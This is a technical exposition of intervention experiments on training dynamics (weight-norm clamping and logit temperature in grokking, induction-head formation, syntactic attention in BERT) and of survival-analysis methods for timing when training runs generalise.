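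Researchers can also clamp the quantity at several values and plot the outcome against them, as pharmacologists do with doses of a drug. If the outcome changes steadily with the clamped value, the mere presence of a clamp cannot explain the change. But raising the quantity usually changes other things too. If one of those affects the outcome and the quantity itself does not, the dose-response curve will look just as smooth.

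### The dispute over the weight norm

*Omnigrok* made the weight norm central to explanations of grokking. On its account, networks can fit their training examples at almost any norm above a certain size, but the solutions that generalise lie near one particular norm, w_c. A network with larger weights quickly reaches a solution that works only on the training examples. The training error is then close to zero, so little happens except that weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. If weight decay has strength γ, the norm falls from its starting value w₀ roughly as w₀e^(−γt), and it reaches w_c at

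t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. In a small transformer, this relation held roughly over two orders of magnitude. Another experiment in *Omnigrok* held a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, and accuracy on training and unseen examples rose almost together. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) developed a more general theory along these lines. Across its 293 runs, the delay correlated closely (0.91) with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms after memorising and after generalising.

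Other researchers doubt that the norm is the variable that matters. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks grokked modular addition and subtraction without any weight decay, while their norm rose throughout training. Truong and colleagues, who defend a role for the norm, summarise four further objections:

- Golechha (2024) observed grokking on digit images and film reviews while the norm was increasing.
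- Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse subnetwork generalised sooner than a dense network with the same norm.
- Notsawo and colleagues (2025) produced grokking by encouraging other properties, such as sparsity, and found that the norm often grew as the network generalised.
- Lyle and colleagues (2025) argued that the effective learning rate drives the transition. This depends on how large each update is relative to the weights.

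Most of these findings show that a network can generalise without its norm falling first, but they do not show whether a different norm would have changed when that same network generalised.

### Clamping the norm

To test this, Truong and colleagues first trained small networks normally on addition modulo 59. The networks generalised when their weight norm was about 54.6. They then repeated the runs with the same seeds but, from an early step, rescaled all the weights after every update to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. The table gives the median number of steps before a network reached 90% accuracy on unseen examples.

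| Norm, as a multiple of 54.6 | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at every norm in the table, so the critics were right that generalisation does not require one particular norm. But the norm strongly affected how long generalisation took. In a finer series of ten clamp levels, the time was proportional to e^(7.64ρ) for multiples ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, so each increase of 0.1 in ρ roughly doubled it. At 1.30 the time was about 30% shorter than this formula predicts. The control run, with the clamp at 1.00, took about as long as a run without a clamp.

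The table also gives some evidence that the effective learning rate is not a complete explanation. With the optimiser used here, the size of an update depends mainly on the learning rate. Raising the norm from 1.00 to 1.15 and the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.008 therefore makes each update about seven times larger relative to the weights. If only this relative size mattered, the network should have generalised sooner, but it took 8,007 steps instead of 4,077. At a given norm, the eightfold increase in learning rate still shortened the time to generalise by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

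One-off changes had little effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30, training restored it, and the network's time to generalise stayed within about 15% of the usual. Holding the norm at values between 0.90 and 1.15 changed that time by a factor of 7.3. Truong and colleagues think this explains a null result by Rupa (2026), who rescaled the features of an image classifier once and found almost no change in the timing of a different transition. A researcher who tried only one-off changes could wrongly conclude that the norm has no effect.

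Short runs can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a delay look like prevention. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) reported that freezing the norm or removing weight decay after memorisation prevented grokking in all six runs, while all three unaltered runs grokked. In the clamp experiments a month later, networks at 1.30 times the usual norm and the lower learning rate in the table took a median of 27,925 steps to generalise, so most would have seemed unable to do so if training had stopped at step 20,000. The six runs that did not grok may have stopped too soon, a problem that survival analysis is designed to handle.

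The exponential relation is consistent with the logarithmic one in the earlier theory, because the clamp prevents the norm from falling. Without a clamp, weight decay shrinks the norm by a constant proportion at each step, so a larger norm takes only somewhat longer to fall.

Truong and colleagues also found cases where the norm had less influence. Many networks use LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size and so cancels most of the effect of making earlier weights larger. In a transformer with LayerNorm, clamping any one group of weights changed the time by at most a factor of two. Without LayerNorm, the exponential relation returned and was about twice as steep as in the simpler networks. On sparse parity, a task where only a few input bits determine the answer, a high clamp had the same effect as weak weight decay. The delay there may therefore come from weak regularisation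 rather than the high norm itself.

### From the norm to the logits

Scaling up the weights also makes the network's logits larger. The networks above were trained to reduce cross-entropy, which depends on the probability assigned to the correct answer. When the logits are very large, that probability is almost 1 on every training example, so the error is almost zero and further updates have little to correct. Large logits could therefore cause the delay even if the norm has no effect of its own.

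In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong separated the two by dividing the logits by a fixed number τ, called a temperature, before computing the error. The temperature is not a weight, so changing it does not change the norm. Each cell below gives the median number of steps before generalisation, followed by the logit scale, which is the average size of the list of logits after division by τ, measured when the network generalises.

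| Clamped norm and temperature | Addition modulo 59 | Addition modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual norm, τ = 1 | 3,675 (23.87) | 1,775 (31.71) |
| 15% higher, τ = 1 | 12,600 (34.31) | 6,050 (43.01) |
| 15% higher, τ = 1.3 | 6,825 (26.50) | 3,050 (35.10) |
| 15% higher, τ = 1.5 | 4,700 (23.13) | 2,188 (31.49) |
| 15% higher, τ = 1.7 | 3,450 (20.89) | 1,762 (29.10) |

At the higher norm, a temperature of 1.7 canceled the entire added delay. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed, so the temperature did not speed up all learning.

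Truong then asked how much of the added delay disappears when the logit scale returns to its usual value. Let T₀ be the time at the usual norm, T₁ the time at the higher norm, and T₂ the time at the higher norm with the usual logit scale. The recovery fraction is

(T₁ − T₂)/(T₁ − T₀).

For addition modulo 59, the usual logit scale is 23.87. No high-norm run had exactly this value, but it lies 22% of the way from 23.13 to 26.50. Interpolating between the corresponding times gives

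T₂ ≈ 4,700 + 0.22 × (6,825 − 4,700) ≈ 5,170 steps.

The recovery fraction is then (12,600 − 5,170)/(12,600 − 3,675), or 0.83. The same calculation for modulo 97 gives T₂ ≈ 2,240 and a fraction of 0.89.

Truong describes the result as the share of the delay that an intervention recovers, because it is not a natural indirect effect divided by a total effect. A natural indirect effect would require each high-norm run to have the logits that the same seed would have had at the usual norm. Logits change throughout training, and a constant temperature cannot reproduce all of those changes. Truong matched only an average over all seeds at a single moment, so individual runs may have had quite different logits.

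Another problem is that the logit scale is endogenous, meaning that it depends on other parts of the process under study, including the outcome. Truong measured it at the step where the network generalised, so the outcome determined when the measurement was made. If logits grew at the same rate in every run and had no effect on generalisation, runs that took longer to generalise would still have larger logits when they did, because more steps had passed.

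Truong also found that, across 12 combinations of norm and temperature for each task, the logit scale alone accounted for about 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, and adding the norm raised this by only one or two percentage points. That pattern could arise even if the logits had no causal effect, so Truong relies on the temperature experiment for the causal claim. The experiment shows that dividing the logits shortens the delay when the norm is fixed. The exact fractions of 0.83 and 0.89 are less certain, because the matching also used the logit scale at generalisation.

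Truong also used the four-way fork from a half-trained network to test whether the repeated rescaling, rather than the norm, might cause the delay. For addition modulo 59, the copy clamped at its norm at the time of the fork took a further 7,200 steps to generalise, and the copy clamped 15% higher took 24,162. Both underwent the same rescaling after every step, so the difference must come from the clamped value of the norm. A copy without a clamp took 4,225 steps, because its norm declined. Truong tried only one fork point and one size of change.

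In networks trained with squared error, a 15% higher norm delayed generalisation by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy. Squared error compares outputs with fixed targets, so it penalises logits that are too large. The logit scale stayed nearly constant whatever the temperature, and Truong therefore concluded that the norm delayed generalisation through some other mechanism, which remains unknown.

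Even under cross-entropy, the evidence from a transformer without LayerNorm is mixed. Raising the norm increased the time from 1,238 steps to 16,112, and raising the temperature at the higher norm then cut it to 3,462. But the measured logit scale fell from 208 to 165 when the norm was raised. If this measurement captured the mediator, the time should have fallen too. Truong considers the measurement too noisy in transformers to give a recovery fraction. The two fractions therefore apply only to small networks without attention, trained on modular addition.

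### Replaying the norm's history

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, studied an extra training objective that makes a network's internal representations similar for examples in the same group. The network was a small transformer learning addition modulo 97. Howe recorded the norm throughout some runs and imposed the same trajectory on others with the same seeds.

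| Training | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 10 of 10 |
| Extra objective, with pairs grouped by *a* + *b* | 22 of 30 |
| Extra objective, with pairs grouped by *a* − *b* | 14 of 15 |
| Extra objective, with random groups | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary objective, with the norm copied from the *a* + *b* runs | 0 of 15 |

The third row shows that the groups did not have to match the task. Howe's explanation is that addition and subtraction need the same periodic features, but a network can satisfy random groups only by memorising them.

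The extra objective doubled or tripled the norm. Copying this rise into ordinary training did not reproduce any benefit, and Howe concludes that the norm was not the mediator. The last row still shows a large indirect effect, but it was harmful. All runs succeeded before the norm's path was changed, and none succeeded when only that path was changed, so the extra objective must have had other effects that largely offset the damage. In the copied runs, the logits grew to around 10,000, which fits Truong's account. The extra objective kept them much smaller, even with random groups. How much a high norm delays generalisation therefore depends on what else the network is being trained to do.

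Howe compared each run grouped by *a* + *b* with the ordinary run with the same seed. At the strongest setting, the median run took 20% less time than its counterpart, but two of the ten runs did not generalise within the limit. At the two weaker settings, the median run took longer than its counterpart. Howe then clamped the norm at 45 while keeping the extra objective. All ten runs generalised, and the median speed-up over ordinary training was 8.6 times. Howe calls this a "standalone" clamp, but the comparison includes no runs with the clamp and the ordinary objective, so it does not show how much of the speed-up came from the clamp alone.

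### The onset of grammar in BERT

Chen and colleagues intervened on syntactic attention in the language model BERT. As BERT learns to fill in missing words, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a noun and its adjective. In each of three training runs with different seeds, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model's score on a grammar test also began to rise abruptly. The model has to pick the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

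The order of events suggests that syntactic attention makes the later improvement possible. On the other hand, seeds with stronger syntactic attention did not produce models with better grammar. To test the link, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training error:

new error = usual error + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

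| Syntactic attention | Error on missing words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Discouraging syntactic attention throughout training removed the two abrupt changes and lowered the grammar score to 0.67. This is good evidence that BERT normally depends on syntactic attention to learn some of its grammar, though the model still learned a good deal in other ways. Encouraging syntactic attention did not improve the grammar score and made the model much worse at predicting words. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention may only need to reach some threshold. That would also explain why differences between seeds did not matter, since every seed could have passed it.

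Briefly discouraging syntactic attention made it appear earlier and more strongly once the pressure ended. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and long enough suppression prevented its abrupt rise. The worst time to remove the pressure was around step 6,000, when the model was partway through learning an alternative strategy. The small advantage from suppressing it for 3,000 steps is weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues chose that duration for its low error at 100,000 steps, and the advantage faded with longer training.

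The added term is also less precise than a clamp. It penalises all attention to grammatically related words, so it may reduce the useful information available to the model as well as preventing heads from specialising. The experiment cannot fully separate these two effects.

### The parts of an induction head

A model can predict that C comes next in the sequence ABCAB by looking for what followed B earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two kinds of attention head do this together. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer then finds the position that follows an earlier B and copies the token there. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly during training, at about the same time as in-context learning (the ability to use examples or patterns in the prompt) suddenly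 improves.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Each input contained two labeled images, followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a long time, the model chose between the two labels at random and its accuracy stayed near 50%. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%.

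Parts that learn together can produce a delay and then a sudden change, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, must each grow from 0.1 to 1, and the error is ½(1 − *abc*)². The slope of the error with respect to *a* is −*bc*(1 − *abc*), or about −0.01 at the start. Each number grows slowly at first because the other two are small, and as they grow they speed each other up. If an experimenter clamps *b* and *c* at 1, the initial slope for *a* is −0.9, so *a* grows about 90 times as fast at first and has no plateau.

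Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to the network. From the start of training, they replaced the activations of some parts with the values those parts should produce, while the remaining parts learned as usual. They kept only one induction head so that the heads could not compensate for each other.

| What they supplied from the start | What the network still had to learn | How the error fell |
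|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Recording that token, matching and copying | Much as before |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| The first layer and matching | Copying the label | Smoothly |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
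| The first layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden change probably comes from three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step. Earlier explanations had mostly neglected copying. Separating the parts also helped explain how the training data affects learning. The network took longer to learn matching, but not copying, when the data had more image classes. Adding more labels made it take much longer to learn copying without slowing matching. Either change delayed the sudden improvement of the whole network.

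They also showed that a part can affect how quickly a network learns without being necessary for the final result. The second layer had eight heads, several of which became strong induction heads. Removing the strongest from the finished network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. When they trained the network from the start with only one second-layer head, it still learned the task, whichever head they kept, but more slowly. Removing heads after training would not have revealed this slowdown.

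These clamps supply ideal values that would not exist so early in a normal run, where each part learns from the imperfect outputs of the others. The experiments therefore show how quickly each part can learn when the others already work. Singh and colleagues also judged whether a curve was smooth mainly by its shape. Their results come from a small network trained on artificial data, so they do not show that the same three parts determine when induction heads form in a large language model.

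### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to a single class, such as dogs. According to Biderman and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that this selectivity harms performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that it is a remnant of early training. Singh and colleagues note that Ranadive and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, intervened on learning mainly by adding penalties to the training error.

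Syntactic attention and class selectivity both arise naturally and seem to explain what the network can do. But suppressing syntactic attention made BERT worse, whereas class selectivity harmed the finished network. Class selectivity may still have been useful earlier in training, but only experiments at different stages of training can settle that.

### Larger models

Small networks make these experiments feasible. Howe's main set of 95 runs took about five and a half hours on one graphics card. Singh and colleagues chose small models partly because they had limited computing power. The BERT experiments used a 12-layer model and ordinary English text, which makes them the most realistic of those described here, but each condition had only three seeds.

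Howe wrote in July 2026 that nobody had tested whether the findings on grokking carry over to larger models and natural data. Truong listed larger transformers as a next step for the work on logits. LayerNorm is a particular obstacle because the total weight norm loses most of its meaning in networks that use it. Truong and colleagues found that in a transformer with LayerNorm, only the norm of the final weights, which convert activations into logits, was nearly constant at the point of generalisation. Clamping that norm had only a weak effect.

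There is newer evidence on induction heads from large language models, but it addresses a different question. Biderman and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that these models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. An induction head can therefore matter much more at one stage of training than at another, so repeating the clamp experiments in a large model would require tracking the effect over time.

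Forking a training run could reduce the compute these experiments need. If researchers fork a run after 90% of its steps, each extra copy needs only the last 10%, but structures that formed early are already in place. Forking early and stopping soon afterwards also saves compute, but it cannot show whether an effect lasts. In BERT, the benefit of briefly suppressing syntactic attention was measurable after 100,000 steps but later disappeared.

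## Survival analysis of when a network learns

When Truong and colleagues froze the weight norm or removed weight decay in six runs, none of the networks had generalised by the time training stopped. They might have done so later, or never. Medical researchers face the same uncertainty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis, the statistics of how long an event takes to happen. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) traces the field back to a table of births and deaths that John Graunt published in 1662. Survival analysis can also be applied to training, with each run as a subject and learning as the event.

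### Runs that have not finished

Let T be the epoch at which a run generalises, by some fixed rule such as exceeding 95% accuracy on unseen examples. Two functions describe how T varies between runs:

- The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), is the share of runs that are still waiting to generalise after epoch t.
- The hazard, h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t), is the chance that a run generalises at epoch t if it has not done so before. In continuous time it becomes a rate, such as 0.1 per thousand epochs.

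S(t) is the product of 1 − h(u) over all epochs u up to t, because a run that has not generalised by the end of epoch t must have failed to generalise at each of those epochs.

A run is censored if observation stops before the event. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, use the standard notation, in which T is the time of the event and C is the time at which observation stops. The data contain only the smaller of T and C, and a marker showing which it is.

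The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival function from such data. Suppose a researcher starts six runs with a limit of 50,000 epochs. Three generalise, at epochs 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. A power cut ends another at epoch 25,000, and the last two reach the limit without generalising. At each epoch where a run generalises, the method considers the runs that had neither generalised nor stopped earlier, and multiplies the current estimate by the share of them that did not generalise at that epoch.

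| Epoch | Runs still waiting | Share that do not generalise now | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.833 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.444 |

The interrupted run counts among the waiting runs until epoch 25,000 and then drops out. Treating it as a run that never generalises would give a final estimate of 0.5, and leaving it out would give 0.4.

The average of T is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the last two runs would have done after epoch 50,000. The restricted mean survival time (RMST) avoids this by counting each run only up to a fixed horizon. It equals the area under the survival curve, which here is

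10,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.833 + 20,000 × 0.667 + 10,000 × 0.444 ≈ 36,100 epochs.

If the researcher follows every run until its event or the horizon, the restricted mean survival time (RMST) is the average of min(T, horizon), where T is the time of the event. Li (2026) uses the RMST in *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* to measure how long a training algorithm takes to leave a region around its starting weights. Li reports restricted means for neural networks because a few very slow runs can dominate a full mean, which would also require a limit on how long the runs still inside the region at the horizon could take to leave.

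These methods assume that censoring is independent of T, at least among runs with the same measured characteristics. A 50,000-epoch limit on every run satisfies this assumption, as does a power cut. If a researcher stops runs that seem unlikely to learn, the remaining runs are unusually promising, so the Kaplan–Meier curve falls too fast.

Training studies contain several kinds of incomplete observation. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that models acquired a skill in 142 of 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size. Both exceptions involved the hardest multiplication task. One model never reached 50% accuracy. The researchers stopped training the other at step 18,000 for lack of compute, although models of other sizes had needed between 43,000 and 56,000 steps. The shortened run provides almost no evidence about whether that model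 could learn to multiply, so the two exceptions are one failure and one missing observation.

Researchers who save only occasional checkpoints also face interval censoring, meaning they know only that an event happened between two checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies ten Pythia models with different seeds at each size, and places the emergence of a skill midway between the first checkpoint that has it and the one before. Interval censoring matters little if the gaps between checkpoints are small compared with the differences in timing between runs.

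A shared cut-off date can also bias the analysis. Xu and colleagues study medical records that all end on one date, so recent patients have had less time to fall ill. A prediction model that can infer a record's age may learn how long the patient was observed instead of the patient's risk. A laboratory that stops all its runs on the same day would have this problem if it had changed its default settings along the way, because runs with the newer settings would have had less time to generalise. Xu and colleagues recommend including only cases that could have been observed for the whole period of interest.

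Some runs end in another event, such as divergence, where the training error rises and does not recover. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) repeats each experiment with 20 seeds and reports the percentage that diverge. This percentage is a reasonable summary if all the runs have the same length, but it doesn't show when they diverged. In a study of learning, treating a diverged run as censored assumes that it was still as likely to learn as the other runs, which is implausible. Statisticians instead treat divergence as a competing event and estimate the probability of each outcome separately.

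### The Cox model

Researchers who want to relate the hazard to several settings at once usually choose the Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape, and each setting multiplies it by a constant. If x₁ is 1 for runs with high weight decay and 0 for the rest, exp(β₁) is the hazard ratio between the two groups. A ratio of 2 means that, at every epoch, among runs that have not yet generalised, those with high weight decay generalise at twice the rate of the rest. It does not mean that they take half as long. If 60% of the runs without high weight decay have not generalised by some epoch, the model implies that 0.6², or 36%, of the runs with it have not generalised either.

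The model is fitted by looking at each event in turn and asking which of the waiting runs it happened to. With one setting x, the probability that it was run i is

exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ),

where the sum covers all the runs still waiting. The baseline hazard cancels out, so the analyst never has to estimate it to find β. A censored run simply appears in the sum until observation stops.

Handling unfinished runs in this way does not remove confounding. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 per thousand epochs with a large training set and 0.05 with a small one, and weight decay has no effect. If 80% of the runs with high weight decay use the large set, but only 20% of the others do, the average hazards at the start are 0.17 and 0.08. An analyst who ignored training set size would find a hazard ratio of about 2.1 for weight decay, even if every run were observed to the end. Including training set size in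 the survival model removes this bias, but an unmeasured confounder would still bias the estimate.

Full Cox analyses of training runs seem to be very rare. The closest published example treats facts, not runs, as its subjects. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifier codes of 800 medical terms. Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was correct. They then trained the model for up to 20 epochs and recorded the epoch at which it first gave each code correctly.

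By epoch 20 the model had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. After adjusting for how often terms and codes appear in the medical literature and in curated databases, the Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 2.7 for latent knowledge (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). But latent knowledge was not randomly assigned, so something else that makes a code easy to learn could also have helped the model guess it beforehand. The analysis also used only one model and one set of training data, so the confidence interval does not measure how much the result would vary between runs.

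### A study of 960 runs

Hampton and colleagues apply survival methods to complete training runs, although they fit no Cox model. Their 960 runs fall into 13 groups of experiments. The best known part crosses four settings and accounts for 160 runs. Another 100 runs compare a complete configuration called Sphere+Fourier with an ordinary baseline, using five ways of dividing the data, five seeds, and networks of one and two layers. Sphere+Fourier combines projection with normalised output weights, larger logits, periodic starting values for the embeddings, and no weight decay. They trained all 100 networks for the full 50,000 epochs.

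| Configuration | Generalised | Mean epoch among those that did | RMST | Fell back at some point | Above 95% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one layer | 8 of 25 | 37,350 | 45,952 | 0 | 8 |
| Sphere+Fourier, one layer | 25 of 25 | 768 | 768 | 1 | 25 |
| Baseline, two layers | 25 of 25 | 18,368 | 18,368 | 22 | 23 |
| Sphere+Fourier, two layers | 25 of 25 | 1,608 | 1,608 | 7 | 20 |

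In the first row, the 17 runs that did not generalise each count as 50,000 epochs:

RMST = (8 × 37,350 + 17 × 50,000) / 25 = 45,952.

The mean of 37,350 describes only the fastest third of the baseline runs. With one layer, Sphere+Fourier reduced the restricted mean survival time (RMST) by 45,184 epochs (95% interval 39,480 to 49,128). Hampton and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the five data splits and the five seeds separately, because the 25 runs share them and so are not independent.

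The size of this difference depends on the horizon. If training had stopped at epoch 10,000, the baseline's RMST could not have exceeded 10,000 and the difference could not have exceeded 9,232. A longer horizon would probably have increased the difference. An RMST therefore needs to be reported with its horizon and the number of runs that had the event.

In the experiment that crossed four settings, the effect of projection depended heavily on the other three settings. Each cell below gives the RMST over ten seeds, again with a horizon of 50,000 epochs.

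| Weight decay | Output weights normalised | Logit scale | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| No | No | 10 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 50,000 | 5,820 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 50,000 | 1,240 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 48,820 | 4,500 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

Projection reduces the RMST by about 23,600 epochs on average across all eight rows, but the reduction ranges from zero in the first two rows to 48,760 in the fourth. Without weight decay or normalised output weights, no network generalised within the limit, with or without projection. Projection was not necessary either, since all ten networks generalised without it in three of the four settings with weight decay. A Cox model with one coefficient for projection would assume the same hazard ratio in every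 row and hide these differences.

Sphere+Fourier never generalised within 50,000 epochs in networks of 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, although some baseline networks did. It also did not generalise in any of the ten runs on addition modulo 59.

A survival analysis describes only the event that the researcher defines, and a network that generalises early may not stay generalised. Among the two-layer networks, the Sphere+Fourier runs first rose above 95% accuracy earlier on average than the baseline runs. Only 7 of the 25 Sphere+Fourier runs later fell to 95% or below at some checkpoint, compared with 22 of the 25 baseline runs. The difference in relapses per epoch was even larger, because the Sphere+Fourier runs had on average about 48,000 epochs in which to fall back and the baseline runs only about 32,000. However, slightly fewer Sphere+Fourier runs than baseline runs were above 95% at the end.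 Hampton and colleagues had registered the first crossing as their outcome in advance, but decided to study relapses only after seeing the results.

Hampton and colleagues decline to say what mediated the faster generalisation. The number of directions that the embeddings effectively occupied started near 72 in both configurations and was still similar between them at epoch 1,000, but differed greatly by epoch 50,000. Most Sphere+Fourier networks had already generalised by epoch 1,000, since they took 720 epochs on average in the standard runs. Most of the difference therefore appeared after the generalisation it might have explained. The two configurations also differed in several settings, so even an earlier difference would not have shown which setting was responsible.

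### Keeping only the runs that learned

Many studies of grokking report the average time to generalise among only the runs that grokked. Leaving out the other runs reverses a ranking in one case from Hampton and colleagues' results. With projection, normalised output weights and no weight decay, nine of ten networks with a logit scale of 1 generalised, after 911 epochs on average. With a logit scale of 10, all ten generalised, after 1,240 epochs on average. The first setting is faster by this measure, but its restricted mean survival time (RMST), which includes the tenth run, is 5,820 epochs, making it slower. The reversal depends on a single run, so neither measure settles which setting is better, but reporting only the average among successful runs would hide that uncertainty.

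Analysing only successful runs can also distort the relationship between two variables. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, argue that grokking begins at about the model size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. To measure memorisation, they trained networks of different sizes on random labels for up to 5,000 epochs and averaged the times of the runs that finished. In one fit, which uses 3,324 finished runs and excludes 1,076 unfinished ones, the time to memorise grows as e^(11.1f), where f is the share of a network's estimated capacity that the data would fill. The true growth is probably steeper, because the average of the finished runs can never exceed 5,000 epochs. Song and Ye state that their averages describe only completion within the training budget. They handle the delay between memorising and generalising more carefully, and never count an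 unfinished run as a success.

Truong and colleagues estimated how fast the weight norm contracts before a network generalises. For one transformer, they dropped ten of 30 seeds because the network did not generalise in time or because their formula fitted poorly. In the other 20, faster contraction correlated with a shorter delay before generalising (−0.81), so dropping the slowest runs would tend to make the average contraction rate too high. They kept all 30 seeds for a second transformer.

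The problem is worse when the settings differ between runs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained very small networks on addition modulo 10 and found that 20% grokked without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0. If each level had the same number of seeds, about two thirds of the successful runs would have a weight decay of 0.1. The few that succeeded without weight decay probably had unusually favourable seeds. Weight decay and seed quality are therefore associated among successful runs, even if a researcher assigned both at random.

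Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested when in training a brief change in weight decay affects how long a network takes to generalise. They took runs that had fitted their training examples but not yet generalised, and forked each one at many points. In each fork they raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it. Early changes had no consistent effect. When the changes came later, larger increases made a network generalise sooner and larger decreases made it generalise later. This pattern appeared while accuracy on unseen examples was still at chance.

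| Task | Runs screened | Runs that met the criteria | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two numbers are both odd or both even | 1,000 | 105 | 30 |
| Sparse parity | 508 | 24 | 24 |
| Addition modulo 67 | No screening | – | 16 |

In the first task, a run met the criteria if it took at least 5,000 epochs after fitting its training examples to reach 60% accuracy on unseen ones, then improved quickly and finished at 95% or higher. Only 177 of the 1,000 runs finished with accuracy that high, whether or not they met the other requirements.

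The forks can still be compared after the screening because they all start from the same state and differ only in weight decay. However, the results apply only to runs that pass it. The screening also weakens one of Lin and Wang's supporting findings, that the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its initial level while the effects became orderly. They suggest that a long wait in this task occurs only when the forces raising and lowering the norm stay in balance. If so, choosing runs with a long wait also selects runs with a steady norm.

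A second selection happens after the treatment. Lin and Wang stopped the forks at epoch 40,000 and treated those that had not generalised as missing. They measured how orderly the effects were only where all five changes in the same direction produced a time. If a reduction in weight decay keeps a network from generalising by epoch 40,000, the analysis therefore loses the largest delay and the other four results in its set. Recording such forks as "later than 40,000" would have preserved the order. The best evidence that screening did not create the main result comes from the addition task, which used all 16 seeds and showed a very consistent pattern.

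Researchers can often keep the runs that don't learn in the analysis. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which tests a new method of speeding up grokking, trains eight seeds for up to 150,000 steps and reports the first step by which at least half of them have grokked. Runs that haven't grokked by the end count as later than the rest. As long as at least half of the runs grok, this median requires no guess about when the others would have.

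### Hazard ratios and the runs still waiting

Even in a randomised experiment, the two groups are comparable only at the start. The hazard at epoch 5,000 is calculated only from runs that have not learned by then, and the treatment has helped determine which runs those are.

Suppose that half of all seeds are slow, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per thousand epochs, and half are fast, with a hazard of 0.5. A treatment doubles the hazard of every run. At the start, the average hazards are 0.3 without treatment and 0.6 with it, so the hazard ratio is 2. After 5,000 epochs, fast seeds make up 12% of the untreated runs that have not yet learned but only 2% of the treated ones, because nearly all the treated fast seeds have already learned. The average hazards are now about 0.148 and 0.214, and their ratio is 1.45. An analyst might conclude that the treatment wears off, although it still doubles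 the hazard of each run.

The Cox model's central assumption is that the ratio between the groups' hazards stays constant over time. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested this assumption and found violations in all their models. Their curves suggest that this happened because the model stopped learning new terms from the group with latent knowledge by about epoch 10, when few were left, but was still learning terms from the other group at epoch 20. The hazard ratio therefore favoured latent knowledge early on but must have fallen below 1 later, for the few terms that remained. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi interpret their hazard ratio of 2.7 as an average over the 20 epochs, so a different limit would have changed it.

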